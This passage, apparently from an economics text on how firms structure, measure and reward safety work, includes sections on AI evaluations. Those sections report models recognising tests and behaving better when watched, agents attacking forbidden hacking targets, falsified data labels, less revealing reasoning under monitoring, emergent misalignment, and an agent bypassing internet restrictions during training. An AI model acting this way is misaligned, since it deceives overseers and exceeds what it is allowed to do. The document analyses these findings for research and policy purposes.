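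A firm with $200 million in assets might sell a product that has a 2% chance of doing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. A $3 million test would halve that chance, preventing $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm can lose no more than its assets, so the test would save it only 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, and the firm would skip it.

A negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care, can work better. If a court would count the test as proper care, running it removes the firm's entire expected liability of $4 million, which is more than the test costs. But the firm then pays nothing for the remaining 1% risk, so it may sell a product that does more harm than good. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when precautions cost money, whereas Shavell's model measures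 care as effort. In this example, negligence works better under either assumption.

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 bought full cover against causing a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules may improve decisions about risky activities but can also keep out some firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe the precautions firms take.

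### Why firms change pay and structure together

Besanko and colleagues observe that firms often change their structure and their pay at the same time, which they take as a sign that each change often depends on the other to succeed. For example, when Citibank reorganised its corporate banking business in the mid-1990s, it also dramatically changed incentive pay for its senior managers.

The table uses their formulas to show how strong this dependence can be. It gives total surplus for the earlier case in which only safety work spills over, with θ = 0.8. In the first row, each manager's pay has a slope of 0.7 on one product's profit and zero on the other's, which is the best contract for product heads paid only on their own product.

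| Pay | Product heads | Functional heads |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.7 on one product only | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Best contract for each structure | 2.27 | 2.34 |

An owner who starts in the top left corner gains 0.31 by changing only the pay and another 0.07 by also changing the structure, so pay matters more in this case. But if she changes the structure and keeps the old contracts, she loses 0.62, because the head of features then has no reason to work on one of the two products.

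The other tools depend on structure too. An internal charge requires someone who knows the drill well enough to estimate its risks but does not gain from a low estimate. A discretionary bonus for helping the vacuum cleaner division requires a superior who can see what happens in both divisions. To use either tool, the owner has to decide who reports to whom and who sees which information.

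## Can safety work be measured well enough to reward it?

Pay, internal charges and discretionary bonuses all require someone to judge how much a manager has done for safety. Profit figures reflect safety work less fully than they reflect work on features, a difference left out of the calculations so far. The owner of the drill firm sees within months what a stronger motor adds to sales, but her accounts never show the fire that a better battery test prevented.

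### Rewarding one task when two matter

Holmström and Milgrom begin *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents argued for a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmström and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right. When two tasks compete for a person's time, rewarding one discourages work on the other, because every hour spent on the unrewarded task is an hour of lost pay.

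Their starkest case is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can check whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. Suppose he will work 40 hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how he divides them, so she can ask him to spend most of them on careful work. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, he puts every hour into speed. The fixed fee is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so this problem is separate from the risk premiums in Besanko and colleagues' model.

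When both tasks are useful but neither is indispensable, the owner should weaken the reward without always removing it. Suppose that the drill's profit figure reflects features but not safety, and that the head of the drill division does some safety work anyway. In the notation used here, Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives the best slope as

a = (γ − βδ) / (1 + rσ²(1 − δ²)).

If safety and features are worth the same (β = γ = 1) and rσ² = 2, the slope is 0.33 when the tasks do not compete (δ = 0) and 0.20 at δ = 0.5. If safety is worth twice as much as features (β = 2), the slope at δ = 0.5 is zero, so the owner pays a flat salary even though she could measure and reward the feature work.

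Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of similar stores that the chain owns typically receive no incentive pay. Unlike an employed manager, a franchisee also owns the store's long-term value, so he has a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales. The pattern fits the theory, though it may have other explanations.

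Their other remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, is not always possible. The same factory worker controls how quickly and how carefully a product is made, and an engineer who decides where a drill's battery goes also partly determines how safe the drill is.

A firm can also use rules. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer that cannot measure people's main work well should set tighter limits on how they spend their time. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this problem. A firm that cannot reward battery safety might forbid any launch without a heat test.

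### A firm that records half of its safety work

The model of Besanko and colleagues can show when poor measurement favours a separate head of safety. Let the measured share, φ, be the fraction of safety work's value that appears in the profit figures used for pay. Without spillovers, the drill's measured profit is

π̃₁ = φβx₁ + γy₁ + ε₁,

while its true profit still contains the whole of βx₁. Besanko and colleagues do not consider this case, so the results here come from adding φ to their formulas.

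With β = γ = 1, a product head with a slope of a on her own product supplies safety effort of

x₁ = (φ − δ)a / (1 − δ²),

as long as φ is greater than δ. If φ is at or below δ, she does no safety work at all. A first unit of safety effort would raise her pay by φa, but by then she is putting a into features, which makes that unit cost her δa. A steeper slope raises both amounts in the same proportion, so the owner cannot solve the problem by paying her more for profit.

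A head of safety does not work on features. If her pay has the same slope, s, on both products, her effort on each is φs/(1 + δ), which is positive whenever φ is. The table shows effort per product for φ = 0.5, rσ² = 2 and ρ = 0. The owner chooses the best slopes for each structure, treating the two products alike.

| Effort competition δ | Safety effort: product heads | Safety effort: head of safety | Surplus: product | Surplus: functional |
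|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

When the tasks do not compete, poor measurement hurts the functional structure more. When only half of safety work is recorded, safety effort falls by about half from 0.50 under product heads, and by two-thirds from 0.33 under a head of safety. The owner still gives the head of the drill division a fairly steep pay slope (0.46) because it also rewards work on features, and it encourages some safety work too. The head of safety's slope rewards only safety work, half of which goes unrecorded, so the owner cuts it from 0.33 to 0.22.

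A separate head does more safety work only once δ passes about 0.35, and even at δ = 0.5 her effort is only 0.05, compared with 0.67 if the owner could order it. The owner would do slightly better by paying her on one product alone, which would raise her effort on that product to 0.11 and leave none for the other. Product divisions are still more profitable in every row, so an owner who cares only about profit would choose product heads at δ = 0.5 and get no safety work from them.

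Even with spillovers, the functional structure can lose its lead in profit when safety work is poorly measured. In the earlier case with θ = 0.8, ξ = 0 and δ = 0, it earned 2.34, compared with 2.27 for product divisions. If the accounts record only half the value of safety work, including half of the spillover, the functional structure earns 1.27 and product divisions earn 1.28. The head of safety still does more safety work than the product heads, at 0.52 per product compared with 0.40.

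Poor measurement is therefore a reason to separate safety from features when the two compete for a manager's attention. It is also a reason not to rely on profit-based pay for whoever then runs safety. If that person would do substantial work without incentive pay, as Holmström and Milgrom assume, a flat salary could produce much more safety work than these figures suggest.

### Five years without a failure

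An owner might instead reward the head of the drill division for a good safety record. Suppose the drill has a 2% chance each year of a serious battery failure, and her work halves it. This is a large improvement, but it only raises the chance of five years without a failure from 90% to 95%.

A bonus for a clean record would mostly reward luck, because a clean record is weak evidence that the manager reduced the risk. If the owner initially saw a 50% chance that the manager had halved the risk, five years without a failure should raise her estimate to only 51%. She would need about 290 such years to be 95% sure. A failure within the five years would change her estimate more, but it would still leave a one-in-three chance that the manager had halved the risk.

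A difference in risk is easier to detect across many products. A firm with fifty such products would expect about five failures in five years at the higher risk and two or three at the lower one, although a single fault in a shared part could cause several of them. Firms also count more frequent events, such as near misses or minor injuries. The extra data reduces noise but doesn't capture what the measure leaves out. These events may have different causes from the accidents that matter most, as with injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery.

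### Testing an AI model thousands of times

AI developers have less trouble with small numbers because their pre-release tests, called evaluations, can put a model through thousands of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, describes an evaluation based on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the next turn of every task, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools.

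An automated monitor then checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. It raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor flagged none of the 54,218 tasks at its highest level, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Even if the tasks were typical and the monitor missed nothing, this result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 18,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. A service that handled a million such tasks a day could then have about 55 cases daily.

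### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, running more tests will not correct the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, its developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 6%. If the next version recognises 50%, the measured rate falls to 5%, and a head of safety whose bonus depended on that rate would earn more, although nothing has changed for users.

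*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

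These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume the models answered honestly, and they drew their real transcripts from public sources, which may not resemble any one developer's traffic. The scores also depend on how the questions are worded, and a set chosen for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study.

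Some models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can search it for such remarks. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that these remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. They treat such rates as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

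There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this in 2025. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about their situation, and less often when the researchers introduced reasoning about being tested. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between models' remarks about being tested and good behaviour.

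The problem extends beyond the largest developers' models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Developers therefore cannot correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness.

### Two tests of the same model

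OpenAI's results for Astra show how much can depend on the choice of test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation from very difficult hacking exercises, each with a legitimate target and a planted one that was off limits. With the models set to reason for as long as possible, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. On its launch page, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" and cited figures of 48% and 0%.

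The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a related test that OpenAI also reports in the card. The test simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

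A bonus based on OpenAI's test would have paid out in full, but one based on AISI's would not. Neither result shows how Astra would behave in real use. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If the model attacked because it thought nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. Test awareness can also make a model look safer than it is.

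Apollo Research also spent three days testing Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

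The simulation of Codex tasks has a similar weakness. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which supports the original result. But this check cannot rule out awareness that a model does not write down.

The monitor also used the models' chains of thought to judge misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in them. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. The AI publication Transformer quoted OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now".

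OpenAI acknowledges many of these limits. In a revision of 9 September, it added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside test awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, had given the Codex result without mentioning test awareness. A firm that based pay on such headline figures would reward results that its own researchers consider incomplete.

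### Whose work improved the score?

A firm cannot tell from a safety score, even an accurate one, who improved it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's answers. A more capable model may also score better simply because it understands an ambiguous request, and the head of safety would then get credit for other people's work on capabilities.

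A developer can measure the effect of some safety work more directly by testing the same model with and without it. OpenAI did this for a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated office tasks, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which already behaved better. A team's measured contribution can therefore shrink because other teams have improved the model's behaviour.

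### Safety work that developers can measure well

Resistance to attack is probably the easiest kind of safety to measure, because testers can usually see whether an attack worked. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an agent would read, such as a web page. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The testers had no reason to be lenient, and counting repeated attempts is realistic because real attackers also try more than once.

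These measures become less useful as models improve. On OpenAI's test of such attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so further work can barely raise the score. OpenAI had already dropped two older tests because recent models scored near the maximum. A manager rewarded on such a test would soon have no reason to keep working on the problem, even if attackers found new methods.

To measure behaviour in ordinary use, developers can try to make tests more realistic. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI compared its tests with records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The comparison helps AISI find out whether a model recognises a test from the task or from the computing environment, and so which of the two to make more realistic. But a realistic test of one setting does not cover the other settings in which people will use a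 model. An audit of benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that they do too little to measure how alignment works in actual use.

Most of the safety work that developers can measure best is product-level, meaning safeguards for one product, such as a confirmation policy or a filter against malicious instructions. Training-level safety work, which changes a shared model and so affects every product built on it, is harder to measure because its results depend on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, a developer should be wary of giving one person both kinds of work and a large bonus for test results, because that person would have reason to neglect the training-level work. The developer could instead reward product teams for safeguards that withstand new attacks, pay the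 people responsible for training-level safety a mostly fixed salary, and let people who gain nothing from a good score, such as the outside assessors OpenAI has pledged to host, choose the tests.

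## How far does one product's safety failure reach the others?

The case for a single head of safety depends on θ, the safety spillover between products. A firm that could measure safety work perfectly would still need to know which products that work helps. Studies of restaurants, toys and cars give some idea of the size of this spillover outside AI. For AI developers, the best evidence comes from experiments on how faults spread within and between models.

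### Lost reputation and shared faults

Suppose a battery failure in the drill reduces the drill's profit by 100. Customers also buy fewer of the firm's vacuum cleaners because they carry the same brand, even though they may be safe, and this reduces the vacuum cleaner's profit by 40. If a vacuum cleaner failure would have the same effects in reverse, preventing a drill failure protects 0.4 times as much vacuum cleaner profit as preventing a vacuum cleaner failure, so θ is 0.4 through reputation alone.

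Products can also share a technical fault. If the drill and the vacuum cleaner have similar batteries, a test that prevents a given number of drill failures might also prevent half as many vacuum cleaner failures. In that case, shared faults alone would make θ equal to 0.5.

Both effects can operate at once. If s is the reputational fraction and t the technical one, then for two similar products

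θ = (s + t)/(1 + st).

With s = 0.4 and t = 0.5, θ is 0.75, above the 0.70 at which functional departments became more profitable in the earlier example. Either effect alone would leave θ below 0.70. The firm could also reduce θ without reorganising its managers by selling the products under different brands or giving them different batteries.

### Restaurants that share a name

Comparing a restaurant chain's franchises with the restaurants it owns can test whether managers neglect a reputation they share. A franchisee keeps the profit from her own restaurant, but the chain bears the damage if her dirty kitchen puts customers off its other restaurants. When the chain owns the restaurant, it both keeps the profit and bears the damage.

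In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie studied 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Inspectors gave each restaurant a score out of 100, but customers rarely saw it until January 1998, when the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. If customers had been judging a restaurant by its chain, the cards should have made the chain's reputation matter less.

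Before the cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independent ones, and franchised restaurants scored about 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones. At Burger King, the gap between franchised and company-owned restaurants was 4.89 points, roughly what an inspector deducted for one food-temperature violation. After the cards, Burger King's gap was 0.1 points, and the gap across all chains became negligible.

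This is good evidence that a shared reputation creates a spillover and that people who keep only their own unit's profit partly ignore it. But the average gap between franchised and company-owned restaurants was small. The mean score of all restaurants rose from about 77 to 90 after the cards appeared, so showing customers each restaurant's hygiene seems to have mattered far more than who owned it. Chains also inspected their franchisees, which probably narrowed the gap.

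The evidence from changes of ownership is mixed. When 34 restaurants passed from franchisees to the chain before the cards were introduced, their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But when 20 passed from the chain to franchisees, their average also rose, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind may make improvements when they take over.

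### Toys with lead paint

Toy makers sell many products under many names, so researchers can see which ones customers connect. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examines American sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. In 2007, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all of the recalled toys came from China.

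At Christmas 2007, manufacturers' sales of the types of toy they had recalled were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their other types of toy had no extra loss in sales, and even sold better than those of manufacturers with no recalls. The version of this study that Freedman and colleagues published in 2012 also found no spillover to a manufacturer's dissimilar toys.

The pattern is clearest for RC2, which recalled about 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine trains and accessories. The table compares Christmas sales in 2007 with those in 2006, after adjusting for sales at the start of each year.

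| Toys | Change in sales |
|---|---|
| RC2's Thomas vehicles | −58.5% |
| Other firms' Thomas vehicles | −42.9% |
| Other firms' toys that were neither vehicles nor Thomas toys | −21% |
| RC2's toys that were neither vehicles nor Thomas toys | Slight rise |

Sales of RC2's other vehicles fell about as much as sales of its Thomas vehicles. The damage therefore depended more on the type of toy and the character on the box than on the manufacturer. Customers may not have known which company made which toy, since Mattel, for example, sold toys under the Fisher-Price name. They may also have thought that a fault in a painted train gave them little reason to worry about a plush toy.

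For RC2's unrelated toys, reputational θ looks close to zero and might even be negative. If parents avoid trains and buy the firm's other toys instead, the head of those other product lines gains from the trains' failure. Freedman and colleagues add that large manufacturers may have limited the damage by promoting their other lines. They also warn that tastes in toys change quickly, so it is hard to know how well a toy would have sold without the recalls.

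### Car firms with several brands

A car company can keep its brands separate while sharing engineering between them. In *The cloud and its silver lining*, Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021) studied 124 car models sold in the United States from 2006 to 2015, with 559 recalls. To isolate the effect of other models' recalls, they left out any model that had been recalled itself in the previous year.

Recalls within a brand reduced sales of its other models, so a Toyota Corolla recall would tend to reduce Camry sales. Recalls of a sister brand, such as Toyota's Lexus, had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that sister brands are unaffected, because the estimate for them (−0.70) was less precise but almost the same as the one for models of the same brand (−0.73). Neither figure is a simple percentage loss, since the effects varied with price and advertising. When a model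 had a large advertising budget, a sister brand's recall increased that model's sales.

Two studies from the early 1980s, cited by Freedman and colleagues, found that a recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for rivals' cars of similar size. They found no such drop for the manufacturer's other cars. Together, the toy and car studies suggest that reputational damage spreads most between products that customers see as alike, and often spreads little between products that share only an owner.

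Sales figures are less useful for measuring technical spread, where several products share the same fault. They show which products customers avoided, but not how many of those products contained the fault or how much a firm could have saved by testing a shared part once.

### Damage to rival firms

The toy recalls also hurt firms that had recalled nothing. Their Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25% lower in 2007 than in earlier years, perhaps because parents blamed a practice common to the whole industry. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only about a tenth of such a loss, so its owner has little reason to prevent the losses that fall on other firms, whether the firm is organised by function or by product.

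Evidence from the car industry is mixed. Borah and Tellis studied Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler and found that recalls increase negative online discussion, which can damage rivals' sales and share prices (University of Washington, *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms' rivals, too*, 2015). But Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) found that a car brand's recall raised the sales of substitute brands, and Giannetti and Srinivasan found gains for other firms from the same country.

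The most likely explanation is that rivals lose when customers think those rivals share the cause of the failure, and gain when the fault seems limited to one firm. If customers switch to a rival, the failing firm loses more than the industry does, so its owner may have more reason to prevent failures than the industry as a whole.

### Shared model weights

AI developers often build several products, such as a chat assistant and a coding agent, on one model. These products share the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A fault in the weights is present in every one of these products, although the situations that trigger it may rarely arise in some of them.

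A fault in one kind of task can also spread to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model, meaning they trained it further, on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect depended on the training's apparent purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

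It is also less common than the first results might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions selected after the experiment, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the other 12 models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one of the two.

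Stopping the training early usually prevented the problem. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming detectably misaligned. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned overall and fitted the training data equally well. The two results may be compatible, because a model usually fits its training data less closely when training stops early.

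Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

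(r′ − r)/(1 − r).

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the rate worsened by 40 points out of a possible 80. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Similar models trained on the same questions with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers seem to have caused the change.

The highest and lowest scores should both be interpreted cautiously. The model with the highest score also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The model with the lowest score has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged.

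Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, but the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether very large models are more susceptible.

Failures may spread because different kinds of bad training strengthen the same features inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern shared by bad training on four unrelated subjects and already present in the model before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4%.

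In the same experiments, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment. So if several product teams each contributed a little bad data to a shared model, the harm could be greater than if one team had contributed it all.

These scores describe how faults spread. They don't measure how much profit the firm loses or how well safety training carries over, so they are not values of θ. Fine-tuning one product team's copy of a model also leaves the other teams' copies unchanged. However, θ is probably high for work on the weights that all products share, and it is much lower for a safeguard built into one product, such as a confirmation policy.

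### Shared training data and computing systems

Separate copies of a model can still affect one another if a developer trains one on another's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They trained one copy on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy on the rest.

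The new copy, trained on numbers from a misaligned copy, gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for copies trained on numbers from aligned models. In another test, the misaligned copy wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. A copy trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

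Traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If one of two identical models takes a small training step and the other then learns to imitate it, even on unrelated data, the second model's weights will almost always shift partly in the same direction.

This kind of spillover mostly stays inside the firm. A rival with a different base model would be unlikely to pick up the fault from the data, but a developer that reuses its own models' output as training data might spread it from one product to another. Inspecting the data would not reveal the fault, so someone has to record which model produced which data. A product head has little reason to do this for her colleagues' benefit. The experiments were deliberately artificial, however, and the simpler traits they tested, such as a preference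 for owls, did not always transfer.

Developers also use shared systems to run and restrict their models. In September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a limit on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. On either account, problems in some of OpenAI's work delayed much of the rest.

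If one team's failure stops ten similar projects, including its own, for the same length of time, nine-tenths of the total delay falls on other teams. Each of those teams loses as much time as it would from a failure of its own, which corresponds to a θ of 1. A project head who answers only for her own schedule would ignore the delay to the other nine projects when deciding how carefully to restrict her agents.

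Some pauses are narrower. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These pauses covered particular kinds of work and presumably disrupted the other teams less. Both companies chose how much to stop, so the pauses partly reflect how cautious they were and how far they thought the problem might extend.

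### One brand, and one set of regulators

The toy and car studies are the closest guide to how customers would react to a failure in an AI product. They suggest that a failure does more damage to products that look like the failed one or share its name. Customers who know that a chat assistant and a coding agent run on the same model have a better reason to connect them than parents had to connect toy trains with plush toys, even if the two products do different jobs. A business that buys access to the model for its own software may react less if it has tested the model on its own tasks.

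Regulation can spread the effects of a failure further. The 2007 toy recalls led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which also covered products that had not been recalled. In Los Angeles, a television report on dirty restaurants in November 1997 led within two months to hygiene grade cards for clean restaurants as well as dirty ones. A rule on AI models could similarly affect every product a developer builds on them, as well as its rivals' products.

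However, preventing one failure may do little to prevent such a rule, because a rival's failure could still trigger it. This keeps the regulatory part of θ low even when the rule would be expensive. A developer's own safety work could do more to prevent an investigation or order directed at that developer alone.

The ratings in the table are judgements, not estimates from data, about a developer whose products share a model. Each rating applies to the kind of safety work in the second column and leaves out effects on rival firms.

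| Channel | Safety work | θ (judgement) | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model weights | Training-level work on the shared model | High | Every product has the same weights, and narrow faults can spread to unrelated tasks, though unevenly |
| Shared training and computing systems | Tracing training data and restricting what agents can do | High | A weak restriction can expose many projects, and one failure can halt them all, though Anthropic's pauses were narrower |
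| Shared brand | Preventing a public failure in one product | Middling | Recalls hurt similar products and cars of the same brand, but not a toy maker's dissimilar toys |
| Regulators' response | Preventing a public failure in one product | Low | New rules can affect every product, but a rival's failure may bring them about anyway |

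## What accident inquiries say about structure

Accident inquiries show in unusual detail how structure affects safety in organisations, because investigators can read internal documents and question staff. Five well-known cases support different conclusions. BP, Boeing and Wells Fargo had given their business units a lot of independence. NASA had safety staff outside its Space Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for them. Toyota had strong functional departments, which its advisory panel blamed for slow decisions.

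### BP before and after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP appointed a panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries.

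Each refinery was a business unit whose manager had wide discretion. The panel found that BP had never clearly defined what it expected of these managers on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks. The refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety. Refineries reported safety data, but BP combined the figures before they formally reached the refining and marketing division, so nobody there could tell from them which refinery was doing badly. In the model of Besanko and colleagues, the owner sees the same two figures whichever structure she chooses, but at BP the reporting system that came with independent units also affected what senior managers knew.

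Before the accident, BP judged process safety mainly by injury rates. Most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have different causes from explosions. The panel concluded that improving injury rates gave BP false confidence. The Chemical Safety Board found that managers had also rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, the kind of imbalance Holmström and Milgrom warned about.

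BP had also failed to carry lessons from one site to another. In the summer of 2000, its Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three serious incidents in less than two weeks. The chief executive told staff that BP would learn from them, but the Baker panel concluded that it had missed the chance to make lasting changes across the company. The lessons were a spillover, because work to understand the Grangemouth incidents could also have protected Texas City. Independent refinery managers had little reason to pass such lessons on and could decide how far to follow them.

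Structure cannot be the whole explanation, however. All five refineries had the same corporate structure, but the panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Every refinery had serious weaknesses, some of which seemed to date from before BP bought it. The panel also thought head office might have made process safety worse by imposing so many separate initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff.

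The panel's charter did not allow it to investigate the root causes of the Texas City explosion, so its report is better evidence about BP's general management than about why the refinery exploded. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), quotes the Chemical Safety Board on budget cuts as another likely cause. BP set targets for cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. A central head of safety might have resisted these cuts or lost part of her own budget to them.

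The Baker panel recommended a single process safety system, clearer accountability, better indicators and an independent monitor. It left responsibility for safety with refinery managers, but asked BP to support them better and hold them to account. The monitor reported that BP had met almost all of its targets for 2009, although much work remained.

### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP had reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its recent offshore drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. The blowout suggests that BP had not applied the Baker panel's lessons everywhere, but it does not show that the panel's recommendations failed in refineries, which were all they covered.

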